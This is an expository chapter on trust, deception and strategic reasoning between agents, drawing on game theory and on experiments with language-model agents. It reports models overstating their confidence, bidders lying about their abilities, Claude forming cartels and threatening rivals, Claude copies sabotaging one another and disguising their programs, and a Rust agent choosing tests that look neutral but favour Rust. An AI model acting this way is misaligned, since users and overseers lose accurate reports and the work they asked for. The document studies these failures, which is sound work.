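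When one failure would lose the second fee, the agent's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. Let *δ* be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − *δ* the weight it puts on the second. A bluff on a hard job wins the first fee but has an 85% chance of losing the second. Bluffing every time is therefore worthwhile if

*δ* > 0.85 × (1 − *δ*)

or roughly when *δ* is above 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard jobs, about 65% of them if Mara starts with half-and-half beliefs. It can't be completely honest, because she would then go back to excusing its failures.

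A strategic agent might also report low confidence on an easy job. This can benefit the agent only if Mara treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one, which requires high reports to be at least as common on hard jobs as on easy ones. Suppose 60% of agents are honest. They give every easy job a high report, so at least 60% of easy jobs get one. Only strategic agents give hard jobs a high report, so at most 40% of hard jobs get one. A high report is therefore better evidence of an easy job than a low one, whatever the strategic agents do. They can reverse this only if Mara thinks that honest agents are a minority. Arghal and colleagues prove that even then, an agent that understates its confidence on easy jobs must also overstate it on some hard ones.

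### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position. They told it its true chance of success each time, so misjudging its own ability could not explain a false report. They collected 4,000 reports, varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98.3% of those it would probably complete.

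The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks and how often an agent in equilibrium would have done so. The patient column averages three settings, in which the weight on the first fee ranges from 0.05 to 0.45. The impatient column uses a weight of 0.65.

| The agent's reputation | Patient: model | Patient: theory | Impatient: model | Impatient: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 59% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
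| Does not survive a failure | 56% | 57% on average | 69% | 100% |
| Too poor for the user to delegate at all | 45% | No prediction | 53% | No prediction |

The close match in the second row is misleading because the theory's rates for the individual cases behind that average range from 14% to 93%, while the model's barely vary. In the bottom row, the model could gain nothing by bluffing, yet it bluffed about half the time. Its instructions described it as a "strategic" agent whose reports need not match the truth, so some of the bluffing may have been role-play.

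The model did not always bluff where the theory predicts it would, because it misjudged the user. Before each report, it had to state the payoffs it expected. These implied that the user would accept a high report about 68% of the time in cases where she would always accept it. In cases where its reputation was safe, the model expected less than half of the second fee. Its choices were consistent with these expectations, so a model that predicted users better might bluff more.

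The 56% figure also depends on the prompt. Arghal and colleagues report rates from 56% to 86% across five versions, and their main results use the version with the lowest rate.

They also gave the model real mathematics questions, both on their own and as part of the game. For these questions, it had to estimate its own chance of being right.

| | Asked directly | Asked within the game |
|---|---|---|
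| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because the model got more questions wrong, and the researchers could not explain why it did. The narrower gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is better evidence of a problem for users, because it makes the model's confidence a poorer guide to which answers to trust.

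### What the false confidence cost

Arghal and colleagues then calculated how much these reports would reduce a user's earnings. They defined the gains from delegation as what she would earn with a perfectly honest agent, minus what she would earn by doing everything herself. A user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of those gains.

Missing information accounts for 71% of that loss, or about 48% of the gains from delegation, and the user can't recover it by being more sceptical. When an agent gives easy and hard tasks the same high report, knowing about this habit doesn't tell her which task is which, so she can only accept all such reports or reject them all. She could avoid the rest of the loss, 20% of the gains, if she knew how strategic agents report and how common honest and able agents are.

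More capable agents would reduce the damage but not eliminate it. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed their reports would be better off without them if fewer than 64% were able. Even if all of them were able, she would lose 36% of the gains. A user who knows how strategic agents report can do worse than one who believes them if she underestimates their ability. This happens once more than 73% are able, because she turns away agents worth hiring.

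No person took part in the experiment. The user is a formula that applies Bayes' rule perfectly and takes only the current task into account, so it never hires an agent just to find out how good that agent is. The theory covers two rounds, but the model played only the first, and the researchers assumed that strategic agents would always bluff in the second. The 68% is therefore an estimate of the loss to an idealised user who believes one model's reports, and real losses could be quite different.

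### Competing for a contract

In the Confidence Game, the user sees when a delegated task fails, but *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had language models compete for contracts from a client who never found out whether their claims were true. In one of the fifty scenarios, a client wanted a shopping website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could do it for $3,500 but needed 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but needed $6,500, so neither could honestly promise to meet both limits.

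The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. An older model, GPT-4o, played the client, who chose a winner from the bidders' statements alone. GPT-4o also audited the bidders by comparing each statement with the bidder's private profile. Some bidders were told that they could misrepresent their costs or abilities if this helped them win. The rest were told to highlight their strengths, with no mention of deception.

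Ying and colleagues then let each agent adapt. After a five-round session, the agent reviewed what both sides had said and how the client had responded, then rewrote its own instructions. The table shows the results averaged over the six models.

| | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood | False claims per session | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception not mentioned, before adapting | 88% | 48% | 3.3 | 6% |
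| Deception not mentioned, after adapting | 94% | 63% | 3.7 | 37% |
| Deception allowed, before adapting | 94% | 67% | 3.6 | 7% |
| Deception allowed, after adapting | 95% | 76% | 3.8 | 41% |

The agents misstated their abilities in most sessions even when nobody had suggested it, so permission to deceive had little effect on how many sessions contained a falsehood. It had a larger effect on how many turns contained one. Ying and colleagues say the difference between the two conditions vanished after the agents adapted, but the difference in the share of turns containing a falsehood only narrowed, from 18 percentage points to 13.

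It is unclear how much the agents gained by adapting, or whether more lying was the reason, because the study's figures are inconsistent. The client had to pick one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to about 100%. Yet before adapting, when each bidder made a single proposal, both had win rates close to zero, which the study does not explain. The deception figures for these single proposals also conflict. In one-turn sessions, the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen they were 94% and 70% when deception was allowed.

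In longer debates between two bidders, Kimi K2 beat Qwen 66% of the time when the instructions allowed deception and 80% when they didn't mention it. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that lying less helps a bidder win, but the comparison can't show that, because both models had the same instructions in each condition. Qwen also lied less when deception was not mentioned, yet its win rate fell.

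The researchers also told some agents to improve by being honest and others to improve by deceiving. After learning from a single scenario, the Gemini and Qwen agents told to deceive won every contest in nine new scenarios, while the Qwen agents told to be honest won 67%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers to new situations better than honesty does. However, the agents told to be honest still made false statements in about 40% of their turns, so the experiment did not test honest bidding.

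The evidence that the agents lied knowingly is stronger. When they reviewed their own statements afterwards, agents that had adapted without guidance or with advice to be honest recognised every falsehood the auditor had found. Agents advised to deceive missed about 30% of them in some cases. Agents that admitted to deceiving often defended it as necessary, as following instructions, or as ordinary "bluffing".

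A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), cites this experiment as an example of Chinese models lying about their capabilities, but the American models in the same tenders lied about as often. Reuters notes that most of the cases it found came from controlled experiments, many of which researchers had designed to expose failures. Bidders in these tenders had a strong incentive to lie, because an honest bidder had to admit falling short and the client never hired the same bidder again after seeing its work.

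## Mistaken beliefs about another agent's motives

Agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody is lying. Two agents may both want to work together and truthfully say so, yet hold back because each doubts the other's motives.

Suppose Mara and Ines, the outside cryptographer, each have one free weekend to improve the payment service's encryption. If both work on a full rewrite, they finish it. If only one does, she wastes her weekend. Either can instead patch her own part of the old code. Her patch is useful whatever the other does, and slightly more useful if she can borrow from the other's unfinished rewrite. Working on the rewrite is cooperating, and patching is defecting.

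| | Ines cooperates | Ines defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara cooperates** | Both get 4 | Mara gets 0, Ines 3 |
| **Mara defects** | Mara gets 3, Ines 0 | Both get 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither player wants to exploit the other, since a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. But cooperating is risky. If Mara thinks Ines will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects to get 4*p* on average by cooperating and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, by defecting. Cooperating is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 2/3.

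Suppose both are willing to cooperate, but each thinks the probability that the other will is 0.6. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2.4 and defecting 2.6, so both defect by patching the old code, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 she would have got if both had cooperated. On Monday, each finds that the other defected, as she feared.

How much trust they need depends on the payoffs. If half a rewrite were worth 1 instead of 0, a probability of 1/2 would be enough, and Mara and Ines would both cooperate.

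### Doubting that one is trusted

Trusting the other player isn't always enough either. Suppose Mara and Ines are each certain that the other is willing to cooperate, but each also knows that a willing partner will defect if she has doubts. Mara thinks there is a 40% chance that Ines doubts her, so she puts the chance that Ines will cooperate at only 60% and defects. If Ines reasons in the same way, they both defect. Mara's only mistake is about what Ines believes. Reasoning further about each other's beliefs can make an agent even more suspicious.

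*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a study of conflict between states and between groups, shows that doubt on one side can also be enough to make both sides defect. Suppose everyone knows that Mara is willing to cooperate and that she thinks Ines probably isn't. Mara defects to protect herself. Ines, who has no doubts about Mara's goals, expects this and defects too.

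### How deceivers harm honest agents

An honest agent has reason to be suspicious if some agents only pretend to be willing to cooperate. Suppose agents meet at random to play the assurance game, and 30% of them are deceivers who promise to cooperate and always defect. A willing agent who cooperates earns 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, slightly more than the 2.7 she would earn by defecting. If the share of deceivers rises to 35%, cooperating earns 2.6 on average and defecting earns 2.65, so willing agents stop cooperating. Everyone then earns 2, including pairs of honest agents who could have earned 4 each by cooperating.

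The damage here depends only on the share of agents believed to be deceivers. A false rumour that 35% of agents are deceivers would do as much damage as an actual share of 35%, even if there were no deceivers.

An agent that trusts less to protect itself from deception may ignore honest partners. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes tests of both excessive trust and excessive distrust. In one, an agent used reports from four scouts to choose between options, such as two routes. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the agent that any scout might lie. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

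In the other test, four agents discussed a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, and individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with distrust, because agents sometimes don't volunteer what only they know.

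Anthropic argues that making agents more or less sceptical in general would fix one problem and worsen the other. But the same model did best on both tests, so an agent can apparently get better at judging which reports to trust.

Training an agent to resist exploitation may also make it dishonest and aggressive. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a competitive business simulation. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and to training against hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training, but because both were removed together, the result doesn't show which was responsible.

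### Spirals of suspicion

The steps agents take to protect themselves can also increase suspicion. Students of international relations call this the security dilemma. A state that fears attack builds weapons, its neighbour sees them as a threat and builds its own, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later described the arms race before the First World War this way.

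Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the spiral of mistrust between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which puts much of the blame on errors of judgement. Andrew Kydd later showed, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), that rational states can fall into the same spiral simply because they are uncertain whether the other side is peaceful.

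A peaceful act reassures the other side most when they see it before choosing. Suppose Mara goes first and Ines watches, and each believes there is a 0.6 probability that the other is willing to cooperate. If Mara defects, Ines will too, and Mara gets 2. If Mara cooperates, a willing Ines will cooperate in return if she reads Mara's action correctly. If Ines mistakes cooperation for defection 10% of the time, Mara's expected payoff from cooperating is 0.6 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.16, so she cooperates. The pair that failed when they chose simultaneously now usually succeeds. But if Ines misreads cooperation 20% of the time, the expected payoff falls to 1.92, and Mara defects.

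Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat the game. The players take turns going first, and each cares only about the current round. Suppose Mara and Ines are both willing. At the start, each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is hostile, meaning she always defects. Each misreads cooperation as defection 5% of the time.

1. Mara cooperates, but Ines misreads this as defection. By Bayes' rule, her probability that Mara is hostile rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%.
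2. Ines goes first in the next round and defects to protect herself.
3. Mara doesn't know that Ines misread her. A willing Ines would seem to defect only if one of them had misread the other, which has a probability of 9.75%. Mara's probability that Ines is hostile rises to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0975), or 72%.
4. Mara defects from then on, and so does Ines.

Each agent can truthfully say that the other started the conflict. They never recover, because each would expect even a willing partner to defect, so a defection doesn't show whether the other is willing to cooperate.

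If Mara could see that Ines had misread her, she would understand why Ines defected and keep cooperating until Ines read her correctly. A single correct reading would show Ines that Mara is willing to cooperate, because a hostile player never cooperates. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when both players can see every misreading, two willing players eventually settle into cooperation. Mara and Ines could therefore come to cooperate without saying anything about their goals, if each could reliably show the other what she thought had happened.

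Making misreadings rarer reduces conflict less than one might expect. Kydd concluded from a single-round model that conflicts between peaceful states would be a small share of all conflicts, especially with better information, but Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over many rounds. In their model, players remember only the other side's latest move, as successive generations of two hostile groups might. These players eventually try cooperating again, because after many rounds they realise that an old misreading could easily have started the conflict. But if misreadings are rare, an apparent defection is stronger evidence of hostility, so the players wait longer before trying again.

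With Mara's payoffs and an initial suspicion of 20%, players who misread each other 5% of the time try again every seven rounds and spend about 18% of rounds in conflict. If they misread each other only 1% of the time, they try again every thirty rounds and still spend about 14% of rounds in conflict.

Evidence from real conflicts is harder to interpret. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that Croatian villages within range of Serbian radio, which broadcast nationalist programmes for Serbs, voted more for extreme Croatian nationalists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat this as evidence that distrust drives spirals of conflict. The finding shows that hostile messages can provoke hostility, but not that the listeners were mistaken about the broadcasters' motives.

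### Hypergames

In the assurance game, Mara and Ines are unsure of each other but agree on the possibilities. Real agents may have different ideas of what the options are or what the other side wants, without realising it. Peter Bennett developed hypergames in the 1970s to describe this. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) describes a hypergame as a set of games, one for each player, containing the players, options and preferences as that player sees them.

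Bennett's best-known example is the fall of France in 1940. French commanders expected Germany to attack either their border forts, the Maginot Line, or through the Belgian plains further north. The main German tank force came through the Ardennes forest between the two, which the French thought almost impassable. In Bennett's analysis, the two sides were playing different games, and the French game did not include the option Germany chose. Writers on hypergames call this strategic surprise.

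Players can also be wrong about each other's preferences. Suppose Ines mistakenly thinks that Mara would get 5, not 3, by defecting on a cooperator. With those payoffs, Mara would do best to defect whatever Ines does, so Ines expects her to defect and defects too. Mara knows the true payoffs and assumes that Ines does too. If Mara cooperates, she gets 0 and may well conclude that Ines exploited her.

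If Mara makes the same mistake about Ines, both defect, and each sees what she predicted. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that such an outcome can be stable, because players who see what they expected have no reason to revise their beliefs. Mara and Ines could work together for years, each sure that the other is selfish, without finding evidence to the contrary.

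One player may know that the two see different games while the other doesn't. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) calls this a second-level hypergame. In a first-level hypergame, neither player knows. A player who knows can correct the mistake or take advantage of it. Models in a mixed group could be in a first-level hypergame when they interpret announcements differently, as they may have done in the Diner's Dilemma.

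Misperceptions can also help agents cooperate. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) describes players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally do better to defect. If each player sees a game in which both care about each other's payoffs, both prefer to cooperate.

### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's August 2026 report also describes an experiment in which agents misjudged one another's motives. Three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same Python program on a shared machine. The researchers told one copy to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

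With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their own programs as harmless or as belonging to another agent.

At first, each agent was following a legitimate instruction that happened to conflict with the others', and none meant to obstruct anyone. But once an agent had locked a rival out, the rival was right to suspect it of obstruction, as in the arms races Jervis describes. The mistaken belief also led to real deception, since the agents disguised their programs to protect them from opponents whose hostility they had partly caused.

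Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: force, in which one agent locked the others out; passivity, in which all but one gave up; truce, in which all three agreed on a solution; and no settlement.

- Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.
- Mythos 5 also settled quickly, and 98% of its runs ended in a truce.

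In some runs that ended in a truce, a Mythos agent first won by locking the others out, then lifted the lockout and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action sooner, and that skill at the task does not guarantee skill at resolving conflicts.

In many of the runs that ended well, an agent realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. The agents then apologised in notes attached to their code, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

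Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5 behaved differently because it considered what the other agents were thinking and was willing to stop when instructions were unclear. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating. This explanation fits the runs, but Anthropic did not test it, for example by prompting the older models to think about why another agent might be changing the code. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a LessWrong post named after the report, raises another possibility, that Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to cooperate.

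The experiment shows how a conflict can escalate, but not how often one would start. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately assigned the conflicting tasks and gave the agents administrator privileges, which they needed to lock one another out. All the agents were versions of Claude. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but it describes no specific case.

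### What disclosing goals can repair

The truces suggest that disclosure can work when agents have misread one another's motives. An agent can stop defending itself once it learns that its supposed saboteur has simply received a different instruction. The agents might have avoided the fight if each had posted its instructions before starting.

A promise to cooperate can't do as much, because a deceiver would make it too, as with Theo's "I share your goal". Even if a willing Ines loses her nerve and decides to defect, she gains from promising to cooperate, because she gets 3 instead of 2 if Mara believes her. In practice, people are often more trusting than this reasoning suggests, as Charness and Dufwenberg's players were when they received written messages.

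Both agents also need to know that the message has arrived. Ariel Rubinstein showed how demanding this can be in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989). Suppose a rewrite will probably be impossible, and only Mara can find out whether it is. If it is possible, her computer automatically emails Ines. Ines's computer confirms receipt, Mara's computer confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a tiny chance of getting lost.

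If Mara gets no reply to her first email, the email is slightly more likely to have been lost than Ines's reply. If the email was lost, Ines heard nothing and would patch the old code, so Mara patches too. Ines knows this, so she patches if her first reply goes unanswered, and the same reasoning applies to every later confirmation. Perfectly rational players therefore never attempt the rewrite, however many messages get through. Talking in the same room would solve the problem, because each could see that the other had heard.

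An agent can also disclose what it believes about its partner's goal, which would address Mara's worry about what Ines thinks of her. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this in a game with 279 people. Each person walked to one of several numbered work stations on a grid. An AI partner had to infer the station from the person's movements, then bring the right tool there. Some people could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, some could see this by pressing a button, and the rest could not see it. Everyone played four layouts three times each.

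Seeing the AI's beliefs made no significant difference to how many steps people took, how long they took, how hard they found the task or how satisfied they were. The number of steps was almost identical across groups (*p* = 0.965). The groups differed only in their written comments. Of the people who could not see the AI's beliefs, 36% said they found its behaviour confusing, while 49% of those who always could described deliberately trying to influence it.

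Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing these beliefs made the collaboration feel better without improving the results. The evidence that it felt better is fairly weak, because the satisfaction scores did not differ significantly. ChatGPT identified the themes in the comments, and one researcher checked them. Amitai and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people trusted a robot or AI agent more when it shared its intentions, but did not perform better with it.

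Disclosure may have had little room to help in this game. A person who saw that the AI had guessed wrong could respond only by moving more clearly, and many people who weren't shown the AI's guess already tried to do that. Amitai and colleagues suggest that the extra information may also have briefly overloaded people. Because the person and the AI had no reason to suspect each other, the result is weak evidence about agents that are close to abandoning a joint project out of distrust. For those agents, the same information could determine whether they continue.

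Disclosing incompatible goals does not resolve the conflict between them. Even after Anthropic's agents understood one another, they still had instructions to write one program in three different languages. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to write a version in each language and keep the one that performed best. The Rust agent privately expected to win and looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

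Correcting their mistake about one another's motives gave one of the agents an opportunity to mislead the others about the contest. Their agreement also left two of the three users without the program they wanted. A person with authority over the project could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before the work began.

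## Reasoning about an agent that reasons about you

The Rust agent that looked for neutral-seeming tests was predicting what the Go and TypeScript agents would infer about its motives. They could have expected this and distrusted the tests, and the Rust agent could have expected their distrust and chosen differently. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, but a real agent has to stop at some step, and another agent that reasons one step further may be able to exploit it.

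Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced a widely used model of such reasoning, the interactive POMDP, in 2005. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes one agent acting over time in a world it can only partly observe. The agent gives each possible state of the world a probability, updates these probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward, counting future rewards. In an interactive POMDP, the agent is also uncertain about other agents' types, which include their beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs can be about the first agent, so the model can represent what Theo thinks Mara thinks of him.

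### A repeated ultimatum game

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses a repeated ultimatum game to show how an agent can exploit this. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives some money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything that round. In a simplified version, Theo is the sender and Mara is the receiver, and Theo has $10 to divide each round in whole dollars.

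The simplest kind of strategic sender only reacts. It opens at $0 and never offers more than $5. It raises its offer after a rejection and tries to lower it after an acceptance, but never returns to an amount that Mara has rejected. It has no model of Mara and responds to her replies as it would to any other change in its environment. Random senders instead offer anything from $0 to $10 with equal probability and ignore her replies.

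Mara reasons one step further by using Bayes' rule to work out which kind of sender she faces. Suppose she first thinks reactive and random senders are equally likely. A reactive sender always opens at $0, and a random one does so one time in eleven. If the first offer is $0, her probability that the sender is random falls to 1/12, or about 8%. Her best strategy is then to reject every offer up to $4. The offer reaches $5 in round six and stays there, so she earns $35 over the last seven rounds. If she thought the sender was random, rejecting offers would gain her nothing, so she would accept them all.

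Theo reasons one step further than Mara by simulating her inference. He values each offer as what he earns now plus what he expects to earn later, given what Mara will believe after seeing it. He opens at $3, which a reactive sender never does, so she becomes certain that he is random. She accepts every later offer, and he offers $1 in each of the other eleven rounds. He keeps $106 and she gets $14. If he had been reactive, each would have earned $35.

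An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "I think that you think" it can represent. Researchers who use interactive POMDPs start the scale at −1.

| Depth | What the agent represents | What it does in the game |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nothing about its counterpart's mind | Raises offers after rejections and lowers them after acceptances |
| 0 | Its counterpart's preferences | Rejects low offers to push a reactive sender upwards |
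| 1 | What its counterpart believes about it | Pretends to be random |
| 2 | What its counterpart thinks it believes | Suspects that a random-looking sender is pretending |

In the full simulations, the depth-1 sender kept 40% to 70% more than the depth-0 receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences. The receiver believed throughout the game that the sender was random. Alon and colleagues point out that the trick depends on which types of sender the receiver considers possible. If Mara didn't think a sender could be random, Theo would have to imitate some other type that she treats more generously than his own.

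### Why a shallower agent stays fooled

Mara's failure looks like carelessness, since eleven offers of $1 in a row ought to make anyone suspicious. But to a random sender, every sequence of twelve offers is equally likely, and Mara has already ruled out the only other type she considers. The general argument that a shallower agent can't recognise a deeper agent's deception has four premises:

1. Every agent can nest beliefs only to some finite depth.
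2. All of an agent's hypotheses about its counterpart lie below its own depth. A full model of an agent that was modelling Mara would have to contain a model of Mara, which would contain a model of that agent, and so on.
3. A deeper agent chooses its actions by simulating the shallower agent's beliefs, so none of the shallower agent's hypotheses describes it.
4. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the hypotheses that an agent already holds.

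It follows that the shallower agent will attribute the deception to whichever of its own hypotheses fits best, however badly that hypothesis fits.

The second premise is the weakest. Mara can recognise what Theo is doing without a full model of his mind. She could add a third type to her list, a "baiter", who always opens at $3 and then offers $1 nine times out of ten. This type has no beliefs about her, so it sits at the bottom of the scale and she can easily model it. Suppose she starts out thinking a random sender is 100 times as likely as a baiter. After offers of $3, $1 and $1, the odds in favour of a baiter are 0.01 × 11 × 9.9 × 9.9, or nearly 11 to 1. She is about 92% sure by the third round, even though she doesn't know why anyone would behave like that.

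If Theo knew about the baiter on her list, he could pick a different pattern. So the argument does show that no finite list of suspicious patterns is safe against an opponent who knows the list. But Theo's knowledge is a strong assumption. In the simulations, the deeper sender knows which types the receiver considers, how likely she initially thinks each one is, and how often she makes mistakes, all of which a real deceiver would have to guess.

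Harsanyi's framework doesn't rank players by depth of reasoning. In an equilibrium, Mara can account for Theo's reasoning about her because she knows how often strategic senders imitate random ones. The argument therefore applies only to agents that reason by nested simulation and stop at a fixed depth. Experiments are needed to determine whether people or programs reason this way.

### An alarm for behaviour that fits no model

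Alon and colleagues accept the second premise but argue that a shallower agent can still protect itself. Mara expected a random sender to pay her about $60 over the game. Theo paid her $14, and a random sender would pay that little in only about three of a million games. She can conclude that he is none of the types she knows, even if she can't imagine what type he is.

The method gives the receiver an alarm that checks, for each type she considers, whether her total earnings fall within the range that type would produce and whether the sequence of offers looks typical of it. For the second check, a program generates 200 sequences that the type might have produced and measures how much a file-compression program can shrink them. A long run of identical offers shrinks far more than a random sequence. The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once every type has failed,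 she rejects all further offers.

Mara's threat to reject everything works because Theo can predict that she will carry it out, even though doing so costs her money too. Suppose she uses only the check on earnings and concludes that the sender isn't random when her total falls in the lowest 5% of what a random sender would pay. A random sender's first three offers add up to $5 or less only 4.2% of the time, so Theo's offers of $3, $1 and $1 fail the check in round three. She rejects the third offer and all the rest, and he ends up with $16 instead of $106. To stay out of the lowest 5% for the whole game, he would have to pay her about $42, but he would still keep $78, so he does better to pay.

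This example also partly answers the objection that a deeper agent can anticipate the alarm. Alon and colleagues assume that it can, and in their simulations the sender varies its offers and makes some of them generous so as not to set the alarm off. The sender still deceives the receiver, but earns less by it. A sender that imitated a random one well enough to pass every check indefinitely would have to pay roughly what a random sender pays, and would do the receiver little harm. The objection is stronger where the checks miss the harm, or where an agent can behave normally for a long time and then betray its counterpart once, when the stakes are highest.

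At one setting, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. A lower ratio does not always leave the receiver better off, though, because both sides lose money when an offer is rejected. Against a sender willing to keep as little as a tenth of the money, the best settings doubled the receiver's average share from 10% to 20%. Against a sender that insisted on keeping half, the receiver got more than 10% only at the most lenient setting. At stricter settings, the sender soon set off the alarm, and both earned little.

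Honest senders also set off the alarm. Even at the most lenient settings, the receiver's average share of the money against a truly random sender fell from the expected 50% to about 40%. The alarm wrongly ruled out random senders in fewer than half of games at those settings and in almost all games at the strictest. With the alarm, the receiver gains about 10% of the money against a deceiver and loses about 10% against a random sender, so the alarm is worth having only if the more flexible deceivers are at least roughly as common as random senders.

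A false alarm matters less when the defensive policy gives up little payoff, as in Alon and colleagues' other game. A coin toss decides which of two payoff tables applies. The row player has an even chance of learning the result, the column player never learns it, and neither sees any payoffs until the end of twelve rounds. Each figure below is the row player's gain and the column player's loss.

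| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table A applies and the row player knows it. A simple row player chooses the top row, which is better on average. The column player infers that the table is A and chooses the middle column, so both get 0. A row player at depth 1 opens with the bottom row instead. The column player infers that the table is B and chooses the left column, which would be harmless in table B but loses 4 in table A. In the simulations, this put the row player about 7 points ahead of the column player on average.

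A column player at depth 2 sees through the bluff and chooses the right column, where the bluffer loses 2 each time. The bluffer has no hypothesis that explains this, so it attributes the column player's choices to random error and keeps losing. With the alarm, it notices that no column player it can model would behave this way and switches to the row with the better worst case, which is the top row in table A. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both get 0 again. An honest player would also choose this row, so the bluffer gives up only its chance to deceive.

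### Reasoning too deeply

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that its counterpart is more strategic than it is. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) introduces this failure with the example of a friend who doesn't return a wave. People usually assume that the friend didn't see it, but someone who reasons further may decide that the friend saw the wave and ignored it, or even arranged the meeting to cause hurt.

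In a simulation of the same ultimatum game, a receiver at depth 2 knew that a sender might pretend to be random. This helped against senders who were pretending. The receiver recognised the pretence and rejected low offers to seem more demanding than it was, and some senders then offered more. But it also suspected senders who really were random, and took five rounds on average to recognise one, compared with two for a receiver at depth 0.

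The depth-2 receiver lost more against the simple reactive sender because it assumes that every sender is either strategic or random. A strategic sender would never open with an offer close to nothing, so the receiver concludes that this one must be random and accepts most of its offers. It therefore never finds out that rejecting low offers would make the sender raise them. In the $10 game, a receiver who accepted the first offer of $1 would earn $11 instead of $35.

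Alon and colleagues present these results as a possible mechanism for paranoia, but the results fit that description only partly. The receiver is slow to recognize random senders because it is suspicious, but it loses more because it believes that nothing it does will affect the sender, which is closer to helplessness. The simulations involved no people, and the researchers propose experiments to test whether people with high levels of paranoia reason too deeply about simple partners.

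The receiver's suspicion also depended on whether it thought the other agent's actions were intentional. In a version where every player often chose inferior actions by mistake, the receiver at depth 2 mistook a random sender for a strategic one that carried out its plans badly, and did not infer an intention to deceive.

The failure arises partly because this receiver can only imagine strategic counterparts exactly one level below its own. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong avoided this restriction in their 2004 cognitive hierarchy model, in which a player assigns probabilities to all the lower levels. A receiver that did the same could recognise a reactive sender and get higher offers from it, though this would take more computation. It could still be too suspicious if its alarm were too sensitive. Alon, Barnby and colleagues suggest that false alarms could produce paranoid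 behaviour even in an agent that doesn't reason deeply.

### How people design and detect lies

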